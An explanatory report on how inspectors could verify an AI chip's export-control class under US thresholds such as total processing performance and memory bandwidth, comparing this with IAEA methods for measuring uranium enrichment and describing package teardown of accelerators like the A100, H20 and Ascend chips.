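# Verifying an AI chip's capability class by teardown, die analysis and performance testing

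## What an AI chip contains and how a hardware line is written

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the faster ones, and an international agreement on AI could rely on the same kind of restriction. Both need a hardware line, which is a numerical limit on a property of the chip such as computing throughput or memory bandwidth. A chip's capability class, such as "controlled" or "permitted", is determined by which side of the line it falls on.

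Verifying a chip's class means establishing it from the chip itself rather than from the seller's word. An inspector can take the product apart and identify its components (a teardown), study the silicon under a microscope, or run the chip and time it. Nuclear inspectors face a comparable task with uranium, but they can classify it mostly by one physical quantity, its enrichment. Chips are harder to classify because the legal measures combine several quantities, some of which are defined only when the chip is running.

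### The parts of an accelerator

A chip factory, or foundry, prints many copies of a circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then saws the wafer into pieces called dies. The die that does the arithmetic is called the compute die. The compute die in Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, measures 826 square millimetres and holds about 54 billion transistors. Dies do not get much bigger than that, because the machines that print them can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time.

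A process node is a generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology. Companies name nodes in nanometres ("7 nm", "5 nm"), but the names no longer match any particular dimension on the die. Physically, a node is identified by the spacing of its repeated features and the shape of its transistors. Older nodes use planar transistors, which lie flat in the surface of the silicon. From roughly the 16 and 14 nm generation onward, manufacturers stood the conducting channel up as a thin fin, and the newest processes use stacked sheets. Both of these designs are non-planar, and the law also distinguishes between planar and non-planar transistors.

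Nearly all the work of an AI model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and that in turn comes down to one small step repeated an enormous number of times: multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. This is a multiply-accumulate, written D = A × B + C. An accelerator gives over part of its compute die to matrix units, blocks of circuitry that perform hundreds of these steps at once. The A100 has 432 working matrix units, and each completes 256 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers in every cycle of the clock, the regular electrical beat that keeps the circuit in step. At its rated maximum the clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. So

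432 × 256 × 1.41 billion ≈ 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.

The industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which is why Nvidia's datasheet gives 312 teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second). This is the peak throughput, the rate the chip would reach if every unit worked in every cycle. Real programs leave some units idle at times, so the rate they achieve, called the sustained throughput, is lower.

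A chip's speed also depends on the length of the numbers it processes. A model can often use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and a matrix unit can usually process twice as many of them in the same time. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, double its 16-bit figure. Anyone who writes a limit in operations per second therefore has to specify the number format.

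High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the matrix units with data from stacks of memory dies beside the compute die. In the generations common today, about a thousand data wires connect each stack to the compute die. When a language model writes text, the chip must reread most of the model's active parameters for each new word fragment, and the speed of this reading often limits the chip more than the speed of its arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, is therefore a second natural measure on which to set a hardware line.

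The package holds together one or more compute dies, usually the memory stacks, and the fine wiring between them, and has electrical contacts underneath. An inspector would normally find the package already soldered to a circuit board, with a metal lid or heat sink covering the silicon.

### The decision an inspector has to make

In the simplest case, an inspector checks one board against one numerical limit in an agreement. The inspector must decide whether the chip is within the limit, but every measurement has some error. A chip at ten times the limit is easy to classify. However, manufacturers design products to sit just under a limit, because the most valuable permitted chip is the one closest to it.

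Shipments are harder to verify because a consignment may hold thousands of boards with the same label, and opening a package down to the silicon destroys it. Inspectors therefore have to open a few units and apply what they find to the rest.

The wording of the line also determines what evidence counts. Suppose a maker takes a fast design, switches off half of its matrix units and sells it as a slow product. The chip may be over a limit on what the silicon could do but under a limit on the product as sold. In the second case, the inspector has to find out whether anyone can switch the units back on. We therefore need to know what the existing rules measure before we can judge how well a method works.

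### Total processing performance and performance density

The most developed hardware line now in use is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency in the US Commerce Department that writes export-control rules, rewrote the line in October 2023 in an entry of its control list numbered 3A090. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip.

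MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 in the formula follows the industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so a reader with a datasheet can simply multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, not that of the running total. In the Bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, or with 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from changing the result by choosing which format to advertise. If a chip's formats give different TPP values, the highest one counts.

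The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. It covers small, efficient chips that stay under a limit on total performance but that a buyer could install in large numbers. Together, the two measures define two tiers.

| Tier in entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any value |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
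| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that meets any one row falls under the entry, but chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. A gaming card and a server accelerator with the same arithmetic performance can therefore fall into different classes.

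A chip with a TPP of 2,400 stays out of both tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of applicable silicon. No single die is that large, so 2,400 is the effective ceiling for a data-centre chip with one compute die on a modern node. Between 1,600 and 2,400, the area needed to stay out of both tiers rises from just over 500 square millimetres to about 750. A larger die can therefore keep a chip in this range out of both tiers, even if the extra silicon does nothing.

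Applicable die area covers "all die area of logic dies" whose process node uses "a non-planar transistor architecture". This excludes memory stacks, which are not logic, and logic dies made on older, planar processes. To calculate the applicable area of a package with several dies, an inspector has to know what each die does and whether its transistors are planar. A chip made wholly on planar nodes has no applicable area, so the formula divides by zero and only the plain 4,800 test gives a clear answer.

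The phrase "summed over all processing units" is also ambiguous. Accelerators contain general-purpose arithmetic units alongside the matrix units, and these can multiply and accumulate too. The usual practice is to count only the matrix units, but the formula's wording could also cover the general-purpose ones. An agreement between governments that distrust each other would benefit from specifying in advance which units count.

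Summation also matters when a package holds more than one compute die, because the die alone does not determine the class. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a foundry might make a die that looks harmless and a separate packaging company might then build it into a product over the threshold.

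### A maximum, a claim or a measurement

The 2023 technical notes give two ways, in consecutive sentences, to determine the number of operations per second in the formula. The rate is to be "calculated at its maximum value theoretically possible", and it is also "assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its published literature. Neither sentence mentions testing a running chip.

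The two answers agree as long as makers advertise honestly, and commercial makers have good reason to advertise the highest number they can defend. The answers differ when a maker understates performance to make its chip look slow. The second sentence is a working presumption, useful to an exporter or a customs officer who has a brochure and no laboratory. It suits a system in which most sellers are American companies that would face American penalties for a false datasheet. An inspector checking a rival state's chips could not rely on it and would have to calculate the theoretical maximum from the number of units, the work each one does per cycle, and the clock rate. The notes do not specify whether "theoretically possible" refers to the clock rate at which the product ships or the highest rate the silicon would tolerate, and the gap between the two can exceed the margin by which a chip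 clears the line.

A limit on theoretical maximum performance also means that testing can more easily prove a chip is over the limit than under it. If a test program drives a chip to a rate equal to a TPP of 4,900, the chip is over a limit of 4,800. If the highest rate anyone can reach equals a TPP of 4,500, the chip may still be over the limit, because programs seldom reach the theoretical maximum.

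Export rules relied on makers' brochures before they covered AI chips. For more than a decade, the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced that measure with Adjusted Peak Performance. The new formula multiplied each processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications by 0.9 for a vector processor (a type common in high-end supercomputers) or 0.3 for any other, then added up the results. The rule controlled computers above 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. If it was unclear whether a machine could perform operations simultaneously, officials were to accept what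 the maker claimed "in a manual or brochure". The 2023 text has "in annual or brochure" in the same place, almost certainly a copying error, and the 2025 reprint repeats it.

The rules now reverse two choices that officials made in 2006. They excluded operations on short numbers, because cheap processors had become good at them and the old formula overstated their scientific value by up to a factor of two. AI runs on short numbers, so TPP counts these operations, weighted by the length of the numbers. The rules also now include memory bandwidth. In 2006 officials considered adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but found that every alternative to the old measure either raised problems of definition or required more of the makers' confidential data.

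### The limits of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a line well above the 2023 ones. Until then the Bureau had reviewed applications to export controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now considers them case by case if the chip has both a TPP under 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. (DRAM is the ordinary type of computer memory, and HBM is a stacked form of it.) The 2023 line still determines whether an exporter needs a licence. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify for case-by-case review, and it makes testing by an independent laboratory a condition of export.

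Total DRAM bandwidth covers all traffic between the chip and its memory, whether the memory is inside the package or elsewhere on the board. It excludes only traffic already counted as "interconnect bandwidth", the combined two-way data rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs. This definition prevents a designer from moving some memory outside the package and declaring only the rest. Applicants must also state the interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory inside the package and the peak power draw, but the rule sets no upper limit on these three.

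The limit of 21,000 looks less arbitrary when compared with actual products. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit. The Bureau also set thresholds around known chips in 2006, when it explained a threshold of 0.04 by citing a processor that would score 0.0384. Thresholds set this way have at least one important product close to them from the first day.

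### What has changed in the text now in force

The 2025 rule reprinted all of entry 3A090 and left the 2023 TPP and density thresholds unchanged. By then the entry had a separate line for HBM sold on its own, covering bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack or package. The 2025 rule also required foundries and packaging companies to presume that advanced chips are controlled unless they can show otherwise, with transistor count as part of the evidence.

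Since then the Bureau has mostly changed who may receive chips. It affirmed in guidance that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reported. A larger revision took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), puts new restrictions on data centres that supply computing to Chinese companies from abroad. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, leaves foundries fewer ways to rebut the presumption of 2025, and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Commerce Department never enforced. The Bureau's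 summary of the rule gives no new figure for TPP, performance density or DRAM bandwidth, so the figures from 2023 and January 2026 appear to still stand.

### Three Nvidia chips against the lines

The A100's 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits give it a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and the 8-bit figure gives the same result, 624 × 8. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.04. The chip is in the upper tier on both tests, but only by 4 percent on TPP and 2 percent on density.

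Nvidia's datasheet lists the H200 at 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, but according to a footnote that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications because a set share of the numbers are zeros. The technical notes count only dense matrices, which halves the figure to about 989.5. That gives a TPP of 15,832 and, on a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 line but below the 2026 limit of 21,000, and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is below the 2026 limit of 6,500. Someone who overlooked the footnote would calculate a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly place the chip over the 2026 limit.

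Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. The trade press lists its performance as 148 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368. If the H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die design as the H200, as reports say, its density is 2.91. The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of that density, so the H20 is 1.3 percent below the threshold.

| | A100 (80 GB) | H20 | H200 |
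|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit throughput (teraFLOPS) | 312 | 148 | 989.5 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 2.91 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Class under the 2023 thresholds | upper tier | outside both tiers | upper tier |

These sums count only the matrix units. Under the wider reading of "all processing units", the H20's general-purpose units would bring its total above 2,400, so the dispute about wording matters.

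The memory row shows the opposite pattern from the others. The H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but almost twice its memory bandwidth, so it is better for some of the work of running a finished model. A line written in TPP and density doesn't account for memory bandwidth. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The H20 itself was unchanged, but it moved to a different class because the government had picked a different property to control.

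### What the silicon shows and what needs power

Each legal measure breaks down into components, and an inspector can reach some of them with the chip switched off.

| Quantity | What an inspector can find in the silicon or package | What exists only when the chip runs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable die area | dimensions and function of each die, shape of its transistors | nothing |
| TPP | number and size of the matrix units | clock rate, number of units that respond |
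| Performance density | the area | the same as for TPP |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | number of memory stacks, number of data wires | data rate on each wire |
| Interconnect bandwidth | number of external links | data rate on each link |
| Peak power | nothing direct | the whole quantity |

Only the area is fixed entirely by the silicon. TPP is a count multiplied by a clock rate, which is a setting. If the A100's matrix units ran at 1.35 billion cycles a second instead of 1.41 billion, its TPP would fall to about 4,780 and its density to 5.8, moving the chip from the upper tier to the lower. The two versions would look identical under a microscope. Conversely, a clock 1.4 percent faster would raise the H20's TPP above 2,400.

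Memory bandwidth is similar. The H200 has six memory stacks with 1,024 data wires each, so at 4,800 gigabytes per second each wire carries about 6.25 billion bits per second. Six such stacks would exceed the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second at about 8.5 billion bits per second per wire, and memory makers already sell stacks rated above 9 billion. An inspector can estimate a range for the bandwidth by counting stacks, but can't tell whether a six-stack package exceeds the limit without also knowing which grade of memory it contains and how fast the chip drives it.

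The exemption for chips outside the data-centre market fits neither column. An inspector might find some hints in the hardware, such as display outputs or a server-style connector, but would have to read the company's sales literature to learn how it marketed the product.

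## How inspectors establish the enrichment of uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element that differ in mass. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, normally by weight, and the word also describes the industrial process that raises this share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent.

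The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, classifies uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and enriched uranium below 20 percent as low enriched. In its glossary of inspection terms, the IAEA estimates that a state with all the necessary facilities would need 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched metal into weapon components. The same state would need 3 to 12 months if it started from low enriched uranium, which must first be enriched further. Inspectors therefore treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a significant quantity in highly enriched material, but 75 kilograms in low enriched material.

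The 20 percent enrichment threshold is a convention, like the limits on chips, since uranium at 19.9 percent behaves almost exactly like uranium at 20.1 percent. However, inspectors can usually measure enrichment precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold an item is on.

Enrichment plants work with uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated. Operators store and ship it in thick-walled metal cylinders, and inspectors often start with one of these cylinders.

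### Gamma rays through the cylinder wall

As uranium-235 decays, it emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Some pass through the cylinder's metal wall, so an inspector can count them without opening the cylinder. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) describes the procedure. The inspector places a detector against the wall and counts for about five minutes. One common detector uses a cadmium zinc telluride crystal, about 15 millimetres across, which works at room temperature. A tungsten shield around the crystal blocks rays from the sides.

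The result does not depend on how much uranium the cylinder holds, because uranium hexafluoride absorbs its own gamma rays. Nearly all the 186 keV rays that escape come from the outermost 1.5 centimetres. Once the layer is thicker than that, more material behind it adds nothing to the count, and the count rate depends only on the proportion of uranium-235. The inspector can then calculate

enrichment = K × R ÷ (F × M)

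where R is the number of 186 keV rays counted per second and F is the fraction of rays that get through the wall. K is a constant that the inspector obtains beforehand by measuring uranium of known enrichment, and M is a small correction for the chemical compound. With the constants that the IAEA gives for this detector, a steel wall 12.5 millimetres thick lets through about 19 percent of the rays. Uranium enriched to 19.75 percent then produces about 124 counts a second, or 37,000 in five minutes.

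F is the weak point of the calculation. Inspectors measure the wall's thickness with an ultrasonic gauge, and an error of 0.1 millimetres for a steel wall shifts the calculated enrichment by about 1 percent of its value. Rust and layers of paint can cause false gauge readings. Mistaking a wall made of Monel, a nickel alloy, for steel can make the result badly wrong. A curved surface, a uranium layer that is too thin, or a neutron-absorbing additive such as gadolinium can each lower the result by several percent, which would help someone trying to hide how enriched the uranium is.

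Inspectors don't need a calibration or the wall thickness if they use a germanium detector, which needs cooling but separates gamma rays of different energies much more finely. Software then compares gamma rays of several energies within one spectrum. An IAEA handbook of inspection equipment from 2011 lists an accuracy of 1 to 2 percent for this method. It works only if the steel wall is thinner than 10 millimetres and the uranium's decay products have had time to build up to a steady level.

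A reading through the container wall covers only the outer layer of the uranium, whichever detector the inspector uses. The inspector has to either assume that the uranium in the middle has the same enrichment or take a sample.

### A few grams in the laboratory

To measure the enrichment more exactly, the inspector collects 1 to 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride gas in a small bottle. The bottle then goes to the IAEA's laboratory under chain of custody, meaning that someone accountable documents each transfer (Chan, Valentine and Russo, 2017, *Scoping study to expedite development of a field deployable and portable instrument*).

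Analysts measure enrichment with a mass spectrometer. The instrument gives the uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238. The two isotopes land in separate collectors, and the ratio of the currents they produce gives the ratio of the isotopes. Collecting both isotopes simultaneously helps, as Chan and colleagues explain. If the supply of atoms fluctuates, both currents rise and fall together, and most of the disturbance cancels out of the ratio.

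The main drawbacks of laboratory analysis are time and cost. The most precise instruments take hours per measurement, results come back well after the inspector has left, and newer shipping rules have made uranium hexafluoride harder to transport. Inspectors therefore use the laboratory selectively. In 2009 the IAEA carried out about 2,000 inspections but analysed only 539 samples of this kind. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the typical uncertainty of on-site radiation measurements at 1 to 10 percent and that of laboratory methods at 0.1 to 1 percent. The laboratory is needed to catch an operator who removes a little material from each of many containers, because each loss is too small for a gamma reading to detect.

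A transportable system called COMPUCEA lets a chemist do the laboratory work at the plant. The chemist dissolves about 5 grams of material in nitric acid, measures the uranium concentration by how strongly the solution absorbs X-rays, and counts the solution's gamma rays in three runs of 2,000 seconds each. Because the solution sits in a standard plastic container, the cylinder wall does not affect the measurement.

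### How certain each method is

International Target Values are the uncertainties that an ordinary laboratory or an inspector in the field should achieve in a single measurement. They are neither legal requirements nor the lowest uncertainties possible under ideal conditions. European specialists drew up the first list in 1979, and the IAEA has published its own since 1993.

Each entry lists a random, a systematic and a combined uncertainty. The random uncertainty covers errors that vary from one measurement to the next, such as the natural fluctuation in a count of gamma rays. The systematic uncertainty covers errors shared by a whole series of measurements, such as a slightly wrong calibration. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two. For low enriched uranium hexafluoride measured with a cadmium zinc telluride detector, it is √(3.0² + 2.0²)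 ≈ 3.6.

All the figures are relative standard deviations. For uranium enriched to 4 percent, an uncertainty of 3.6 percent is therefore 0.14 percentage points, and about two thirds of results should fall within that distance of the true value.

| Method | Material | Random (%) | Systematic (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, cadmium zinc telluride | hexafluoride, 2–5% enriched | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
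| Gamma, cadmium zinc telluride | hexafluoride, over 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Gamma, electrically cooled germanium | hexafluoride, 2–5% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| COMPUCEA | hexafluoride, 0.73–20% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Mass spectrometry | uranium, 1–20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Mass spectrometry | uranium, over 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The mass-spectrometry rows refer to the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 and exclude sampling error, which adds 0.1 percent for low enriched hexafluoride. A third type of mass spectrometer, which takes in the hexafluoride as a gas, reaches 0.07 percent on low enriched material.

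The IAEA derived these values from real inspections for most of the gamma instruments. The cadmium zinc telluride values are "prospective", meaning that specialists calculated them from laboratory tests and limited field trials by adding up the known sources of error. They could be too optimistic if real inspections involve sources of error that the specialists did not include.

A detector with finer resolution does not always perform better, either. The target uncertainty for low enriched hexafluoride is 2.7 percent with electrically cooled germanium but 5.4 percent with germanium cooled by liquid nitrogen. A lanthanum bromide detector, which has coarser resolution than both, falls in between at 4.1 percent. *Uncertainties in Enrichment Measurements* (Berlizov, Krzysztoszek and colleagues, 2024) attributes such gaps to differences in shielding, resolution, efficiency and the count rate each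 instrument can handle.

### Uranium at 19.75 percent

Many research reactors run on uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, which suppliers chose because it is just under the 20 percent threshold. The relative gap is about 1.3 percent, similar to that of Nvidia's H20, whose total processing performance is 1.3 percent below its own threshold.

Suppose an inspector measures this material by gamma rays with a combined relative uncertainty of 2 percent. One standard deviation is then about 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the material's enrichment and the 20 percent limit. If the errors are normally distributed, roughly one reading in four will be 20 percent or higher, although the material is legal. Uranium at 20.25 percent would be measured as low enriched about as often.

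Even 2 percent is slightly generous. The target values have no cadmium zinc telluride entry for hexafluoride between 5 and 20 percent, but the IAEA publishes the formulas behind them. For uranium at 19.75 percent behind 12.5 millimetres of steel, they give the following contributions:

| Source of error | Relative uncertainty (%) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the wall | 1.5 | random |
| Fitting the peak in the spectrum | 1.3 | systematic |
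| Number of rays counted | 0.95 | random |
| Calibration | 0.6 | systematic |
| Combined | 2.3 | |

A longer count would shrink only the error in the third row, and even an endless count would leave a total error of 2.1 percent. The inspector could instead repeat the whole measurement, including that of the wall thickness, at many spots on the cylinder and average the results. That removes most of the random error, but a systematic error of about 1.5 percent remains. This equals 0.29 percentage points, which is more than the gap of 0.25, so longer or repeated measurements with this detector can't settle the question.

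Mass spectrometry can establish that uranium enriched to 19.75 percent is below the 20 percent line. The target uncertainty for the isotope ratio is 0.14 percent, or about 0.17 percent with sampling error included. Because enrichment is the share of uranium-235 in the total, a small relative error in the ratio is multiplied by 1 − x in the enrichment, where x is the enrichment. That factor is about 0.8 here, so one standard deviation is 0.8 × 0.17 percent of 19.75, or less than 0.03 percentage points. The gap to the line is about nine times as large, so the chance of a wrong classification from measurement error alone is negligible. COMPUCEA would also work, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 points and a gap nearly five times as large.

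An inspector who wants to be two standard deviations clear of the line therefore has to leave everything between about 19.2 and 20.8 percent undecided after a 2 percent gamma measurement. With mass spectrometry the undecided zone, or guard band, runs only from about 19.94 to 20.06 percent. A gamma reading is good enough for most cylinders, since uranium for power reactors is nowhere near 20 percent, and the laboratory can deal with the few that are close. (How many cylinders to check in a large stock is a separate, statistical question.)

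### Particles on a cotton cloth

Both methods described so far classify material that the operator presents. Inspectors use swipe sampling to look for traces of material that the operator may not have declared. When uranium hexafluoride leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and leaves tiny uranium particles on nearby surfaces. An inspector wipes these surfaces with a cloth from a clean kit (Wagman, *Life cycle of a sample*) and sends the cloth to a laboratory.

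Environmental sampling dates from the 1990s. Inspectors in Iraq could not take conventional samples at a bombed nuclear site, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels, according to the IAEA. The agency's instruments can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium, and cleaning a building rarely removes every particle. The agency analyses more than 400 environmental samples in an average year and has analysed about 15,000 in total, taken at more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

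The laboratory can use bulk analysis to measure the average composition of everything on a cloth, but the average can hide a few highly enriched particles among many ordinary ones. Particle analysis can find them individually. It uses a beam of ions to knock atoms off a single particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and a mass spectrometer then sorts the atoms by mass. However, the usual way of moving particles from the cloth to the instrument also brings along ordinary dust, which can interfere with the measurement (Spectroscopy, 2025). With the older method of heating particles on a filament, analysts often measure only a fraction of the thousands of particles on a cloth.

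A case from Iran shows how swipe samples can give different results from a cylinder sample. In January 2023, Iran was enriching uranium to a declared level of up to 60 percent at its underground Fordow plant. During an unannounced inspection on 21 January, inspectors found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a way it had not declared. The next day they took swipe samples at the point where operators sample the product. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that the particles contained up to 83.7 percent uranium-235. Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred while it was starting up the process or replacing a feed cylinder.

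On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November. Its contents were enriched to no more than 60 percent. The two findings are compatible because the cylinder holds a mixture of everything that flowed into it over three months, while a particle can preserve the composition of the gas at one moment. The IAEA (2023) reviewed Iran's operating data and concluded that it was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation. It found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium above 60 percent at the plant.

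Inspectors could therefore tell from the swipes that some uranium had been enriched above the declared level, but not how much or whether anyone had intended it. They had to answer those questions from the cylinder and the plant's records. Even so, less than a month passed between the swipe and Iran's written explanation.

### What makes enrichment measurable

Much of this success comes from defining the threshold by a single physical quantity, the proportion of uranium-235. Every method above measures that quantity or something directly proportional to it. A laboratory in another country can repeat the measurement without knowing who made the uranium, how, or for what market. The American chip rule, by contrast, calls for several kinds of evidence.

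Operators can also make uranium hexafluoride uniform by heating a cylinder until its contents melt and mix, so that a few grams represent tonnes. The target value for sampling uncertainty in the isotope ratio is 0.1 percent for low enriched hexafluoride but 10 percent for dirty scrap, the mixed and contaminated leftovers of fuel production. At 10 percent, even a perfect mass spectrometer could not establish whether a batch of scrap near 20 percent enrichment was above or below that threshold. No small part of a chip can represent the whole, because its matrix units, memory and links do different jobs.

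Inspectors can check their instruments against certified reference materials, which are batches of uranium whose composition a standards laboratory has established and guarantees. Two parties that distrust each other can measure the same reference material to see whether their instruments agree before they debate a cylinder's enrichment. The IAEA tested the cadmium zinc telluride detector on four containers of uranium oxide, including one enriched to 19.82 percent, just below the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium.

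The owner also cannot use software to change the reading, because uranium-235 decays at a fixed rate and the inspector brings the detector. A chipmaker, by contrast, could lower a chip's clock rate before an inspection and raise it afterwards. The uranium's owner can still try to deceive the inspector physically, for instance with an absorbing additive or a thin layer of less enriched material against the cylinder wall. But such tricks don't change the isotopes in the rest of the cylinder, so a well-mixed sample would expose them.

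For more than 30 years, the IAEA has also stored its inspectors' measurements alongside the values that operators declared for the same items, which gives it a record of how its methods perform outside the laboratory. Its analysts remove outliers and study the difference within each pair. They count errors that vary from item to item as random uncertainty and shifts common to a whole inspection as systematic uncertainty. The method captures even unidentified errors, because those also affect the differences. Nobody has built a comparable record for classifying AI chips, so any error rate for chips has to come from calculation and a small number of published examinations, much as the cadmium zinc telluride values do.

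All these advantages depend on access. The IAEA (2026) warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them.

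## Inspecting the package: dies, memory stacks and origin

An inspector would normally begin with the package, because the early steps leave the chip working and the later ones destroy it. By the end, the inspector can tell how many dies the chip contains, how large they are, what memory it uses and often which companies made the parts, but can learn little about throughput because the clock rate is still unknown.

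### From the label to the die

The top of a package usually carries a maker's name, a part number and a date code, typically a year and a week. An inspector can read these without harming the chip and use the part number to look up what the maker claims for the product. But whoever packages the chip can print anything on it, and sellers of counterfeit electronics often sand off old markings and print new ones. The date code also shows only when the chip was packaged, which may be long after a foundry made the die. Huawei shipped most of its Ascend 910C accelerators in 2025, and at least some contained dies of a kind that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC says it stopped making around October 2024.

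The inspector next X-rays the package. X-rays pass easily through plastic and silicon but less easily through copper and solder, so the wiring and joints stand out in the image and the inspector can work out where the dies are. A thick copper lid, however, absorbs much of the beam. In computed tomography (CT), a computer combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model. Yole Group, a company that sells chip analyses, used a CT scan to show the layout inside the package of Huawei's Kirin 9000, a phone processor. A chip normally still works after being X-rayed, although a large dose can damage memory cells.

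Counting memory stacks in an image of the package can give the wrong number, because some dies may have no function. According to Tom's Hardware, the original Ascend 910 contains a compute die, an input/output die, four HBM stacks and two dummy dies that Huawei added for uniformity. An inspector who mistook the dummy dies for memory would count six HBM stacks and overestimate the memory bandwidth by 50%.

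Most accelerators also have an interposer, a large sheet of silicon under the dies that carries the wires between them. The research group Epoch AI says it is usually passive, meaning it has wiring but no working transistors. A passive interposer does not count towards applicable die area. But Ahmad and Wagner (2026) point out in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that AMD's MI350X accelerator has active dies in that position, with cache memory and input-output circuits. An inspector who mistook these for a passive interposer would leave out area that may count.

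A technician removes the lid to see the silicon directly, and a careful one can often do this without breaking the chip. Removing the memory is much riskier. Thousands of microscopic solder joints connect each HBM stack to the interposer, usually with hardened resin between them, so prying off a stack tends to ruin the package.

Some packages appear to be built so that their memory is easy to remove. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a scheme in which suppliers put Samsung HBM beside a cheap 16 nm logic die, probably with weak, low-temperature solder. US rules restricted sales to China of HBM on its own, but allowed a chip containing HBM if the chip's throughput was low enough. Buyers could then desolder the memory and use it elsewhere. Patel et al. later said they believed this route had closed, but *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information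 that HBM still enters China inside decoy processors. A throughput test would put a decoy in the permitted class, so an inspector would have to notice that the package pairs expensive memory with a logic die that hardly needs it.

Exposed dies are easy to measure. Epoch AI puts the two compute dies of the Ascend 910C at about 665 square millimetres each. If they were square, each side would be nearly 26 millimetres, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre in both length and width would change the area by less than 1 percent. It is harder to work out what each die does. A purported image of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR shows two compute dies, of about 400 square millimetres each by Epoch AI's estimate, flanked by what appear to be input-output dies. Whether those outer dies count towards applicable area depends on the shape of their transistors, which is not visible in such an image.

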